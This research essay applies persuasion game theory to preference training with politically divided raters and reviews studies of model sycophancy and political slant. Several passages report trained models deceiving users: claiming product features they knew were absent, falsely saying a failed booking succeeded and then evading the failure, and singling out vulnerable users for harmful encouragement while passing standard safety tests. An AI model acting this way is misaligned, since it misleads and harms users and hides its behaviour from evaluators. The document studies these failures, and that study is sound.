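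In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency shifted ratings in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the mean rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These ratings concern harm, so they don't show whether inconsistent raters would rate a vague answer higher or lower. The removed raters might also have held different values from the rest, in which case filtering would have changed whose views counted as well as how reliable the raters were.

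Training depends heavily on which answer raters without a view favor. Suppose 70% of raters have a view and prefer a clear answer to a vague one by 60 to 40, and the other 30% have no view. If those without a view choose at random, the clear answer wins 57% of comparisons. If they choose the vague answer four times in five because it seems safe, the vague answer wins 52%. If they choose the clear answer four times in five because it sounds knowledgeable, the clear answer wins 66% (own arithmetic).

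Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a rater's choices may also drift with stress or distress during the work. If such states shift judgements in the same direction, averaging over more raters won't remove the effect. Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, so that a large pool provides much less information than the same number of independent raters. With a correlation of only 0.05 between raters' errors, 100 raters would be worth about 17 independent ones (own arithmetic). The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare ordinary answers.

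### If raters dislike hedging

So far, quick raters have made vagueness safer because they don't suspect it, but they could also dislike it. A rater in a hurry may think a definite answer shows competence and an answer without a verdict shows that the model doesn't know. Approval training would then produce confident answers.

Suppose raters subtract 0.5 from the score of any answer that gives no verdict. With easily satisfied camps and an accuracy bonus of 0.4, the vague answer's score falls from 1.2 to 0.7. The truth scores 1.0 if the cameras worked and 0.8 if they failed, so the policy becomes honest. With a bonus of 0.1, the vague answer's score falls to 0.55. If the cameras failed, admitting the failure scores 0.5 and claiming success scores 0.6, so the policy says the cameras worked whether they did or not (own arithmetic). The penalty removes the vague answer in both cases, but whether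 the policy replaces it with the truth or with the larger camp's favourite claim depends on the accuracy bonus.

The deduction would also penalize honest uncertainty. Suppose the two best studies disagree. Saying so doesn't change either camp's view and would normally earn 1, but the deduction reduces this to 0.5. A confident claim that the cameras worked earns 0.6 from camp A, even if no verdict qualifies for the accuracy bonus (own arithmetic). Raters who mark down every answer without a verdict would train the policy to express certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

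All this assumes that raters notice the missing verdict. If they object only to tentative wording, training may not remove vagueness. "Road safety depends on many factors, and cameras are one part of a wider approach" sounds confident and contains no "perhaps" or "it seems", but it gives no verdict. Raters who prefer longer answers could also favor vague ones, since a list of relevant factors can easily be longer than a verdict. To test what raters reward, researchers could show them four answers of equal length, covering each combination of verdict or no verdict and confident or tentative wording. Training should make answers clearer if raters reward the verdict, but it could produce vague answers that sound certain if they reward only the confident tone.

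## Commitment: who can bind the policy, and who can see it

Even a rater who reasons carefully about an answer can't tell how far to trust it unless she knows how the policy generally answers such questions. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender has committed to a rule that the rater knows, but in cheap talk she has to work out which rule the sender would have an incentive to follow. In the speed camera example, the ability to commit raises the sender's payoff by a third.

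### The same answers with and without commitment

In the hard-to-please version of the 60 to 40 camps, with no accuracy bonus, camp A approves if it ends up giving the claim a probability of at least 3/4, and camp B approves if it ends up at 1/4 or below.

Suppose a committed sender always says the cameras worked when they did, and says so with probability $q$ when they did not. Hearing the claim leaves listeners at $1/(1+q)$, which is at least 3/4 as long as $q$ is no more than 1/3. Up to that point, the sender's average payoff is

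$$0.6\cdot\frac{1+q}{2} + 0.4\cdot\frac{1-q}{2} = 0.5 + 0.1q.$$

The payoff rises to about 0.53 at $q = 1/3$. If the sender lies any more often, camp A stops approving and the payoff drops to about 0.13 (own arithmetic).

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a way to check that no other rule does better. When every receiver hears the same message, the sender's payoff depends only on the belief $\mu$ that the message produces. Here the payoff is 0.4 for beliefs up to 1/4, zero between 1/4 and 3/4, and 0.6 from 3/4 upwards. Any rule splits the prior into beliefs that average back to it, and the sender earns the payoffs at those beliefs, averaged with the same weights. The best achievable payoff therefore lies on the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the payoff graph. That curve runs straight from 0.4 at $\mu = 0$ to 0.6 at $\mu = 3/4$, and its height at 1/2 is 0.53 (own arithmetic).

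Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender more, however much or little the sender can commit. This bound assumes rational receivers, so a policy trained against a frozen reward model can exceed it by always saying that the cameras worked, which earns 0.6.

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies a sender who can't commit and cares only about what receivers do, not about the state. In its example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is confident enough that it is the good one, and the threshold is again 3/4. The think tank gets 1 if he passes the first reform, 2 if he passes the second and nothing if he passes neither. Replacing 1 and 2 with 0.4 and 0.6 turns this into the camera example.

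The sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so every message it uses must give it the same payoff. If one gave more, the sender would send it in both states. Lipnowski and Ravid show how to find the best equilibrium under this constraint. Their method starts from complete honesty, which here would give the sender 0.6 for saying the cameras worked and 0.4 for admitting they did not. It then makes the message with the higher payoff less informative by mixing in false claims, until camp A's belief that the cameras worked is exactly 3/4 after hearing it. Camp A can then accept the claim just often enough to bring that message's payoff down to 0.4 as well. The sender can't get more than 0.4, because every message would have to leave camp A with a belief of at least 3/4, and the beliefs must average 1/2.

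This is the partly informative equilibrium described earlier for demanding camps, and its speaking rule is the one a committed sender would choose. The payoffs differ only because camp A, at its threshold, always approves if the sender is committed and approves two times in three otherwise. Someone who reads only the answers therefore can't tell whether the sender has committed.

Commitment matters more when the raters are more heavily concentrated in one camp. If camp A has a share $p$ of at least one half, the best payoff is $1-p$ without commitment and $(1+p)/3$ with it. The table also gives the average payoff from complete honesty if everyone believed it (own arithmetic).

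| Camp A's share | Best without commitment | Believed honesty | Best with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A sender that can commit doesn't necessarily commit to honesty. At a 60 to 40 split, it would choose the slanted rule over honesty for the extra 0.03. It would need an accuracy bonus of 0.2 to prefer honesty, the same bonus that a sender without commitment would need (own arithmetic).

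If the camps are easily satisfied instead, a vague answer already earns all the available approval, so with no bonus a committed sender would promise to reveal nothing. For bonuses between 0.8 and 1.1, commitment can also stop listeners from taking a vague answer as an admission of failure, as they otherwise could. The sender would then do best to report success only two times in three when the cameras worked, and to be vague the rest of the time and whenever they failed. After a vague answer, listeners would give the claim a probability of 1/4, just enough to keep camp A content (own arithmetic).

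### Is a trained policy committed?

In one respect, a deployed model is as committed as a sender can be. Its weights stay fixed between questions, so the probability of each answer is set before anyone asks about speed cameras. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights as an example of credible commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a school that adopts a coarse grading policy is similar. The school knows more about each student than the grade will reveal, but it has settled the rule in advance.

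The same policy also answers everyone, and whether this helps the sender depends on commitment. If the sender could tell the camps apart and speak to each privately, its payoff without commitment would fall from 0.40 to zero, because neither camp would believe it. With commitment, it could use a separate slanted rule for each camp, which would raise its payoff from 0.53 to 0.67 (own arithmetic). Prompts that reveal the rater's camp therefore hurt an uncommitted sender facing sceptical listeners but help a committed one.

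For commitment to work, the sender must fix its rule and the receivers must know what it is. Garrido-Merchán points out that a leader whose policy the follower can't observe is not a leader. A rater who sees a few answers can't tell whether the policy affirms one false claim in three or two, so she can't hold the sender to the lower rate by withdrawing her approval at the higher one.

Training causes a further problem because it produces the policy that the weights then fix. *The Algorithmic Advantage* argues that a learner of the kind it studies "can only implement cheap talk". One reason, mentioned earlier, is that the receiver doesn't react to a single departure from the policy. Another is that the learner updates its estimate only for the state and message that just occurred, so it ignores how changing its message in one state affects its payoff in another.

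In the camera example, suppose the policy is at the committed optimum and the cameras have failed. Saying that they worked scores 0.6 and admitting failure scores 0.4, so the learner will make the false claim more often. A committed sender would also consider the effect on true claims, which camp A stops believing once false ones become too common. This loss of trust cuts the payoff from 0.53 to 0.13.

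Unlike this learner, which keeps a separate estimate for every state and message, a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one claim can change its answer to another. Garrido-Merchán writes the gradient for a party that moves first as the direct effect of changing its behaviour plus the effect that comes through the other party's response. Training against a frozen reward model uses only the direct effect, and sharing weights across prompts doesn't add the other.

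Such a learner would not settle at the 0.40 equilibrium either. Calvano and colleagues note that it ends up using messages with equal payoffs equally often. At that equilibrium, both messages have a payoff of 0.4 whether or not the cameras worked, so the learner would use each half the time in both states and its answers would carry no information. Preference training with a penalty would instead return the policy to the base policy's behavior when the scores are equal. That behavior would sustain the equilibrium only if it already left camp A at exactly 3/4 after the claim (own arithmetic). A trained policy is therefore closer to an uncommitted sender than its fixed weights suggest, though it may not reach the best outcome available to such a sender.

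### Specifications and even-handedness tests

A developer can more plausibly commit, because it can consider how people will react and publish rules in advance. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents ask for accuracy about facts and even-handedness on contested political questions.

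Such a promise could benefit even a developer who cares only about approval. If people believed it, honesty would earn 0.50 approval at a 60 to 40 split, against at most 0.40 for a sender nobody can hold to a rule. But the developer would gain still more if people believed the promise while the model always favoured the larger camp, so people need some reason beyond the promise itself to believe it.

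Kamenica and Gentzkow describe what can support commitment. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal have to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, and departing from the registered design invalidates the study. A behaviour specification is a weaker commitment than either of these, because the developer can revise it and a model may fail to follow it even if the developer wants it to.

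A specification also states aims, whereas the theory requires a probability for each answer in each state. A reader can't work out from "Be accurate and even-handed" how often the model will call a false claim true or avoid a verdict it could have given. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lyu and Suen on an intermediate case, in which a sender can commit to a speaking rule but not to feeding it the true state. Similarly, a developer might control how a model words its conclusions without being able to guarantee which conclusion it reaches.

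A specification could fix the meaning of a phrase. Babichenko and colleagues note that without commitment, a sender can't introduce a new message and count on how receivers will interpret it. A developer could reserve "the evidence does not settle this" for questions on which the best studies conflict, and require the model to give a verdict on all others. If readers knew that the model followed this rule, they could tell honest uncertainty from a vague answer.

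Both companies have also published tests of political even-handedness. OpenAI's October 2025 test grades answers to about 500 prompts that differ in political slant. Anthropic's November 2025 test compares a model's responses to pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposite political sides. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test on a deployed model, which comes closer to a visible commitment than a written promise does.

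But these tests mostly vary who is asking or which side the request favours, while the sender's rule in the camera example describes how the answer changes with the truth. A model that gives both sides the same vague answer about the cameras could look even-handed while withholding what it knows. Both tests count refusals, but they may not count a paragraph about the many causes of road accidents as one.

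Counting the answers of each kind isn't enough either, as we saw with vague ones. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a receiver who sees how often the sender uses each message but not how messages depend on the state. The sender can then switch, undetected, to any rule that produces the same frequencies. Under the committed rule in the camera example, the sender says "the cameras worked" in two thirds of cases. If it said so at random two thirds of the time, the count would be the same but the answers would reveal nothing. A sender rewarded only for approval would neither gain nor lose by switching, since receivers who couldn't tell the two policies apart would reward them equally (own arithmetic). Any small advantage of the uninformative policy, such as easier wording, could therefore lead the sender to switch.

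The test would again be better if it used claims the tester knows to be true or false. A policy that affirms one false claim in three would affirm at least one of ten false claims 98% of the time (own arithmetic). The result may not carry over to disputed claims, since a policy could be accurate where raters can check its answers and slanted where they can't.

Users can run tests like these on a finished model, but the raters who shaped it could not, because they judged answers from a policy that training was still changing. They would have learned little about that policy from a test of the released model. A published test can help users interpret answers and give the developer a reason to train differently. It affects the approval that shapes the policy only if the developer uses it in training.

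### Promises that hold some of the time

Commitment can be partial. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) lists several weaker forms, including messages that carry a penalty depending on the state, reports through an intermediary that the sender may influence, and repeated dealings with receivers. The state-dependent penalty resembles the penalty for leaving the base policy.

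*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) analyses a sender who commissions a study but has some chance of influencing the report. It finds that a higher chance of influence can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. A language model in a similar position would follow a published rule for most answers and give whatever answer earns the most approval for the rest. Readers would know how often it departs from the rule, but not in which answers.

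In the camera example, suppose the rule fails on one answer in five, and on those answers the model always says that the cameras worked. The developer can compensate by making the official rule more honest, so that it affirms one false claim in six and the overall rate stays at one in three. The developer's payoff is then still 0.53. This works until the rule fails on a third of answers, when the official rule has to be completely honest. If it fails any more often, camp A can no longer trust the claim enough to always approve, and the best payoff drops at once to 0.40, which is no more than the developer would get with no rule (own arithmetic). *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) finds more generally that partial credibility leaves a sender with a worse range of possible payoffs than full commitment.

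Checkable evidence can sometimes substitute for commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs equilibria in which a sender privately runs an experiment several times, discloses the most favourable result if it is good enough, and otherwise stays silent. The receiver allows for this selection, but under some conditions the sender can still do as well as with commitment. However, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) identifies cases in which a sender who can run extra experiments falls short of the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

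A model that searches the web and cites a study is in a similar position, because the reader can check the citation but not the search. Suppose each study of the cameras is independently right 80% of the time. If the model reads one study and reports it, a favourable result raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 80%. If it reads five and cites a favourable one whenever it finds any, the same citation should raise the probability only to about 60% (own arithmetic). Citations may therefore help an honest model escape suspicion of bias, as Morris's argument suggested, but readers would trust them more if they also knew how the model chose its sources.

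### Receivers who remember

A sender without formal commitment may still keep to a rule if people would stop believing the sender after a lie. Lipnowski and Ravid mention a result by Best and Quigley for a long-lived sender facing successive short-lived receivers. The sender can credibly use only rules that assign each state to one message, although a well-designed mediator can restore the full commitment payoff if the sender is patient. With two states, such a rule reveals either everything or nothing. Reputation would therefore not sustain the slanted rule, which sometimes affirms a false claim and sometimes denies it. It could support honesty, which earns 0.50 on average with demanding camps.

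The sender must be more patient to stay honest when lies are harder to discover. A lie about failed cameras gains it 0.2 today. Suppose listeners always discover the lie before the next question and never believe the sender again, leaving it with nothing from then on. Honesty is then worthwhile if the sender values each later question at least 29% as much as the one before it. If listeners discover only one lie in ten, the figure rises to 80% (own arithmetic). The truth about disputed claims often emerges slowly, so reputation deters lying least where raters disagree most.

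The developer has a reputation to lose in this way, but the policy in training ordinarily doesn't, because each answer is scored separately and a later loss of trust doesn't lower that score. A developer that worries about its reputation has to build that concern into the reward.

Receivers could also make the commitment themselves. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could teach a learning sender to use the receiver's preferred policy by penalising unwanted messages, at least if the sender values future rewards. A single rater has too little influence to do this, but a developer can instruct all raters to mark down false claims even when they like them. In the camera example, this penalty would make the policy honest towards demanding camps if it were at least equivalent to an accuracy bonus of 0.2 and the raters could tell which claims were false.

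## What trained models do on contested questions

When the prompt hides the judge's side, the games predict a vague answer if both camps are content with one. When the prompt reveals the judge's side, they predict an answer tailored to it, unless the reward for accuracy is large enough. Researchers have studied models in both situations, but rarely with these games in mind, so their experiments only partly meet the theory's conditions.

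### Answers to an unknown judge

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. In one test, the models answered several thousand political prompts, and another language model marked each answer for features such as weasel words (phrases like "many experts say" that avoid a firm claim) and empty rhetoric (fluent language that adds nothing).

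On these prompts, weasel words increased by about 9.8% after RLHF and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. Liang and colleagues don't say whether these increases are relative or absolute, but they are probably percentage points, because the chart shows the share of answers with each feature. In that case, about one more answer in ten contained weasel words after RLHF.

The games predict a change in this direction when camps are easily satisfied, but the change is weak evidence for the games. Nobody divided the raters into camps, and the same kind of training increased weasel words by 26.8% in a shopping task with no political camps, so the effect doesn't require divided raters. Weasel words may also have spread because they tended to appear alongside something else that was rewarded, as the covariance theorem allows.

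Weasel words are also an imperfect sign of vagueness, since a vague answer may contain none and an honest report of conflicting studies might contain several. When Liang and colleagues asked people to mark the same features, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. The two models, from 2023 and 2024, are also old and small by current standards.

The shopping task produced a much larger effect. A customer asks whether a product has some feature, and the model has private information on whether the feature is present, absent or unspecified. Customers hope to hear yes, so the task resembles a sender game with only one camp. The table gives the share of each kind of answer from Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF.

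| What the model knew | Said the feature was present | Said it was unknown | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the model didn't know whether the feature was present, the share of its answers claiming that it was rose by about 64 percentage points, and the model almost stopped admitting that it didn't know. A sender with one easily pleased audience and little reward for accuracy would do the same.

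The three conditions were equally common, so a customer who knew these rates would start with a one in three chance that the feature was present. Being told it was present would have raised this to 73% before RLHF, but only to 39% afterwards. Being told it was absent became slightly more informative, because false claims of absence became rarer (own arithmetic).

The figures also allow a rough check of the reweighting formula. If the reward depends on what the model claims and not on whether the claim is true, training should multiply the odds of "present" against "absent" by the same factor whether the feature is present, absent or unknown. For Llama-3-8b, the factor was about 12 when the feature was unknown and 14 when it was absent. For Llama-2-7b, it was about 6 and 7. The factor was only about 3 for both models when the feature was present, but the models then said "absent" so rarely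 that this estimate is imprecise (own arithmetic). This pattern mostly fits a reward that didn't depend on truth, but it can't show whether the evaluators liked the wording or believed the claim.

The models apparently still had the information they failed to report. Liang and colleagues estimated a model's internal belief from the probability it gave each multiple-choice option, and found that its claims followed this belief less closely after RLHF. The models therefore resemble a sender who knows the state, at least when the prompt supplied the fact.

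After RLHF, answers containing weasel words no longer led people to worse purchases in this task, but paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, did about twice as much harm as before. A trained model that avoids outright lies may therefore mislead people more through selective use of true statements than through hedging.

### Why users see a slant

In a survey of 10,007 Americans, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the 24 language models tested as significantly left-leaning. They compared the models' answers on 30 political topics in 180,126 assessments, and one widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the topics. If preference training simply balanced the views of a divided public, Americans should disagree about which way a model leans, or see no lean at all.

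This slant counts against the idea that opposed raters cancel out and leave a neutral answer. It is less of a problem for the games, several of which predict a slant. A reward model that ranks answers by Borda count can put the majority's one-sided answer first even if the majority is only 51%. A pool of raters that leans slightly to the left could then train a model that seems clearly left-leaning to the public. But outsiders know little about developers' rater pools or the questions they rated, so we can't tell from a survey of users whether a model learned its slant from the raters, or whether their ratings strengthened or weakened a slant it already had.

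People can also notice a slant even when most answers are neutral. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a majority of judges classified 80.8% of a GPT model's answers as neutral, 12.8% as liberal and 6.5% as conservative. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the lowest share of neutral answers, at 66.2%. About two thirds of the GPT model's partisan answers were liberal (own arithmetic), so a comparison could reveal a lean that most individual answers don't show.

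When the survey's researchers asked models to take a neutral stance, the models gave more ambivalent answers and people saw less slant. Republicans also reported modestly more interest in using the models. The models were therefore already able to give answers that at least one political group would have welcomed. If their training had strongly rewarded that kind of approval, we would expect them to be more ambivalent without the instruction. One possible reason they were not is that raters like confident answers.

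The survey mostly covered trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. An ambivalent answer to these questions may include all the relevant information the model has, so it isn't necessarily vague in the sense used here. To test whether models omit facts when stating them would seem partisan, researchers would need questions whose known answers one side dislikes.

### When the user states a side

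Models change their answers considerably when the user states a political identity. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Each question came either alone or after a sentence in which the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. The study measured whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans in earlier surveys.

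Without a stated identity, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. The conservative sentence lowered that share to between 14 and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. The progressive sentence raised it to between 85 and 93%, a gain of only 10 to 17 points.

Part of this difference is because the models started closer to the Democratic end and had less room to move in that direction. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, the conservative sentence changed the odds by a factor of about 7 and the progressive sentence by a factor of about 3. The conservative effect is about three times as large in percentage points, but less than twice as large in log odds (own arithmetic).

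Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, which fits a sender game well. Models may already infer an audience from a multiple-choice question with no introduction, so telling them the user is progressive adds little. They asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. When the user's identity wasn't stated, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive user and 19% for a conservative one. When asked who the user might be, the models usually described a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

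This would also mean that a test without a stated identity doesn't fully hide which side the judge is on. But a model's account of what a user wants may not describe how it produces its answer. The identity sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative, although Törnberg and Schimmel argue this can't be the whole explanation.

Their test had the models choose from listed answers, so it couldn't show whether models become vaguer or clearer when they know the user's side. Liang and colleagues examined free text and found more empty and misleading language when political prompts included a left- or right-leaning viewpoint. In one model, Llama-3.3-70b, the share of answers with empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%, and the share with paltering rose from zero to 19%. A model can tailor its answers without making false claims by selecting the true ones that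 suit the user.

### Learning to pick out particular users

These tests measure finished models, so they don't show that approval training taught the models to tailor their answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) observed the learning directly. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

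In one setting, users asked political questions that hinted at their own opinions and gave higher ratings to answers that agreed. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views. In another, users talked about personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from the background on each user in the prompt. It encouraged their harmful plans while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

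A model that had to give everyone the same answer would gain very little by pleasing 2% of its users and displeasing the rest, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please both. The size of a group therefore matters much less when the model can recognise its members, as the games also predict. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

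Average scores can also hide this behaviour. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Williams and colleagues simulated the users with prompted language models and deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. The results therefore show that training can teach a model to target users based on small differences between them, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

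One remedy that Williams and colleagues tried produced behaviour much like a vague answer. Users asked a model to book tickets, but the booking system failed. Because users disliked hearing about the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then removed conversations from the training data when another model judged them harmful. The trained model stopped lying but still didn't admit the failure. Instead, it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, for instance because reading subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. When a penalty applies to lies but not to evasions, evasion can earn the most approval.

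### How current systems treat different topics

In the games, a reward for accuracy should limit tailoring, so a model should tailor less on settled factual questions than on matters of taste. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six recent systems on both kinds of question and on political disputes. Timoneda varied what the user revealed about themselves, whereas the developers' own even-handedness tests mainly vary the slant of the request.

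In each of 7,500 conversations, a scripted user chatted about a topic, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for an answer. The user gradually revealed a view before asking the question, except in some conversations where the user revealed none. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it took no position, even if it described both sides at length. The table shows results for abortion and climate change. The abortion scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and 10 on the climate scale matches the scientific consensus.

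| System | Refusals on abortion, user's view unknown | Refusals on abortion, all conversations | Average abortion position when it took one, across types of user | Average climate answer to strong sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | Mostly moderate | 9.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 10.0 |
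| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | None taken | 9.5 |

Five of the six systems almost never took a position on abortion when they didn't know the user's view. This looks like what the games predict for easily satisfied camps, but in the games the sender has a hidden fact to report, and whether abortion should be legal is not such a fact. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, so a divided public doesn't force a model to be evasive.

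Once users revealed their views, GPT-5.5 gave strong conservatives moderate answers and strong liberals answers in favour of legal abortion. DeepSeek's answers shifted much more, though it took a position in only about a quarter of them. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives, compared with 5% or less for every other group. For the five systems that usually refused, the averages are based on few answers, and only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remains under Timoneda's harshest assumption about what the refused answers would have contained.

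A system may also refuse to take a position after leaning towards the user's view. DeepSeek and Mistral usually took no position when asked directly, but their earlier replies had moved towards the user's view as the user revealed more. An audit that scored only the answer to the final question would miss this shift.

The same systems all tailored their answers about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Neither this question nor abortion has a factual answer that could earn an accuracy reward, and the scripted user made their side clear on both. If only the user's approval mattered, we would expect every system to tailor its answers on both topics. Timoneda concludes that restraint on abortion is a policy, because a partisan answer could embarrass the company in a way that an answer about pizza could not. The restraint might also come from raters who penalise signs of partisanship, as in Morris's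 model, since few people would see an answer about pizza as partisan. The audit can't separate these explanations.

On climate change, four systems gave sceptics almost exactly the same answer as everyone else. Something in the systems' training must have outweighed the user's approval, whether it was raters who valued accuracy, the developer's rules or a strong tendency in the base policy.

The other two systems gave way to sceptics in different ways. Grok took a position but shifted it, saying in roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Gemma took a position in only a little over half of its answers to sceptics, against at least 96% for other users, though the positions it took stayed close to the scientific consensus. This is the closest case in these audits to withholding a fact through vagueness, because Gemma could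 state the fact and usually did, but often left it out when the user would have disliked it. A sceptic who received such an answer couldn't know that Gemma had taken a position with other users.

### Pretraining, written policies and safety training

A model may take sides for reasons that have little to do with raters. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes. The models nearly always took a side, although some questions encouraged this by listing the possible answers. In disputes between two countries with different languages, the models tended to support the country whose language the prompt used.

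Alali and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the bias comes from pretraining, since Turkish and Greek texts may present a dispute over Aegean islands differently. But the language of a prompt is also evidence of the user's nationality, so a model that had learned to please its users could favour Turkey in Turkish and Greece in Greek even if its pretraining text had been balanced. An English prompt that mentioned the user's nationality would help separate the two explanations.

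Comparing models before and after preference training seems like a more direct test. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models and five base models, which had only been through pretraining. The two groups' answers are difficult to compare because a base model continues text instead of answering questions, and may follow a question with another question.

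A model's political answers can also shift after training on something unrelated to politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Both copies gave substantially different political answers from the original model, but their answers were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. A change in a model's political answers after training therefore doesn't prove that the raters held the views it now expresses.

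Developers' choices seem to explain some of the differences between models. In tests by Alali and colleagues, DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China's conduct and territorial claims, while most other models opposed the government on each. Grok changed between two releases that Timoneda tested about five months apart. When the earlier release, Grok 3, took a position, its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 on the abortion scale. Grok 4.3 no longer moved its answers towards liberal users' views but still moved them towards conservative users' views. This fits the political aims that xAI's leadership has stated for Grok, but outsiders can't tell whether the company intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training.

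Neither example necessarily rules out an effect of raters, because a developer can apply its policies through them. The developer writes the raters' instructions on what counts as a good answer, and a rater who follows an instruction to prefer balance will reward it whatever her own politics. In the sender game, this would change the receivers' payoffs. If a written policy took effect through the ratings, we may be unable to separate its effect from that of preference training.

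Safety training might also make a model avoid contested subjects, if a habit of declining dangerous requests spreads to awkward ones. But a general aversion to sensitive subjects would not explain Timoneda's results, because every system condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. Gemma never refused to do so, although it refused every question about abortion and gun control. Timoneda ran Gemma locally, so filters on a company's website can't explain its refusals either. Gemma must have learned in training, directly or indirectly, to treat these topics differently.

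Safety training also doesn't always override training on approval. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training of their simulated-feedback models, and harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The models did score better on standard safety tests, so those tests could have made the mixture look more effective than it was.

### Experiments that change the raters

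Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training copies of the same model on feedback from different groups. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the theory. In each run, two copies of a model learned from the same questions and candidate answers, but one received simulated feedback from a mostly Democratic audience and the other from a mostly Republican one. On 160 new questions, the copies diverged in the expected political directions in all three model families tested.

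Because everything except the feedback was the same, neither pretraining nor a developer's policy can explain the consistent direction of the difference. Stronger preference training also drove the copies further apart, as the reweighting formula predicts. Some of the total divergence may be due to chance, since the experiment had no pairs trained separately on the same mix of feedback. The size of the effect varied between model families and depended partly on the prompt.

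In *PoliTune* (2024), preference training on right-leaning answers shifted Llama3-8B to the right on a political questionnaire. Feedback from real raters can have narrower effects. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), models trained on liberals' feedback about emotional awareness scored slightly higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' feedback, but their toxicity scores did not differ.

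These experiments support a basic assumption of the comparison, that the raters' side can influence the model's answers. They don't test the games' predictions about vagueness. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, the answers used in training had to choose a listed option, which ruled out vague answers. No published experiment seems to have varied the balance between two camps of raters while letting the model write freely and counting how often it left out a fact it could have given.

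Some of the data needed for an experiment on camps already exist. The PRISM dataset links people's ratings of model answers to their demographic details. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition, the selection of a panel by lot, to this dataset to change whose feedback counts. The experiment would also need data on each rater's view of the disputed claims.

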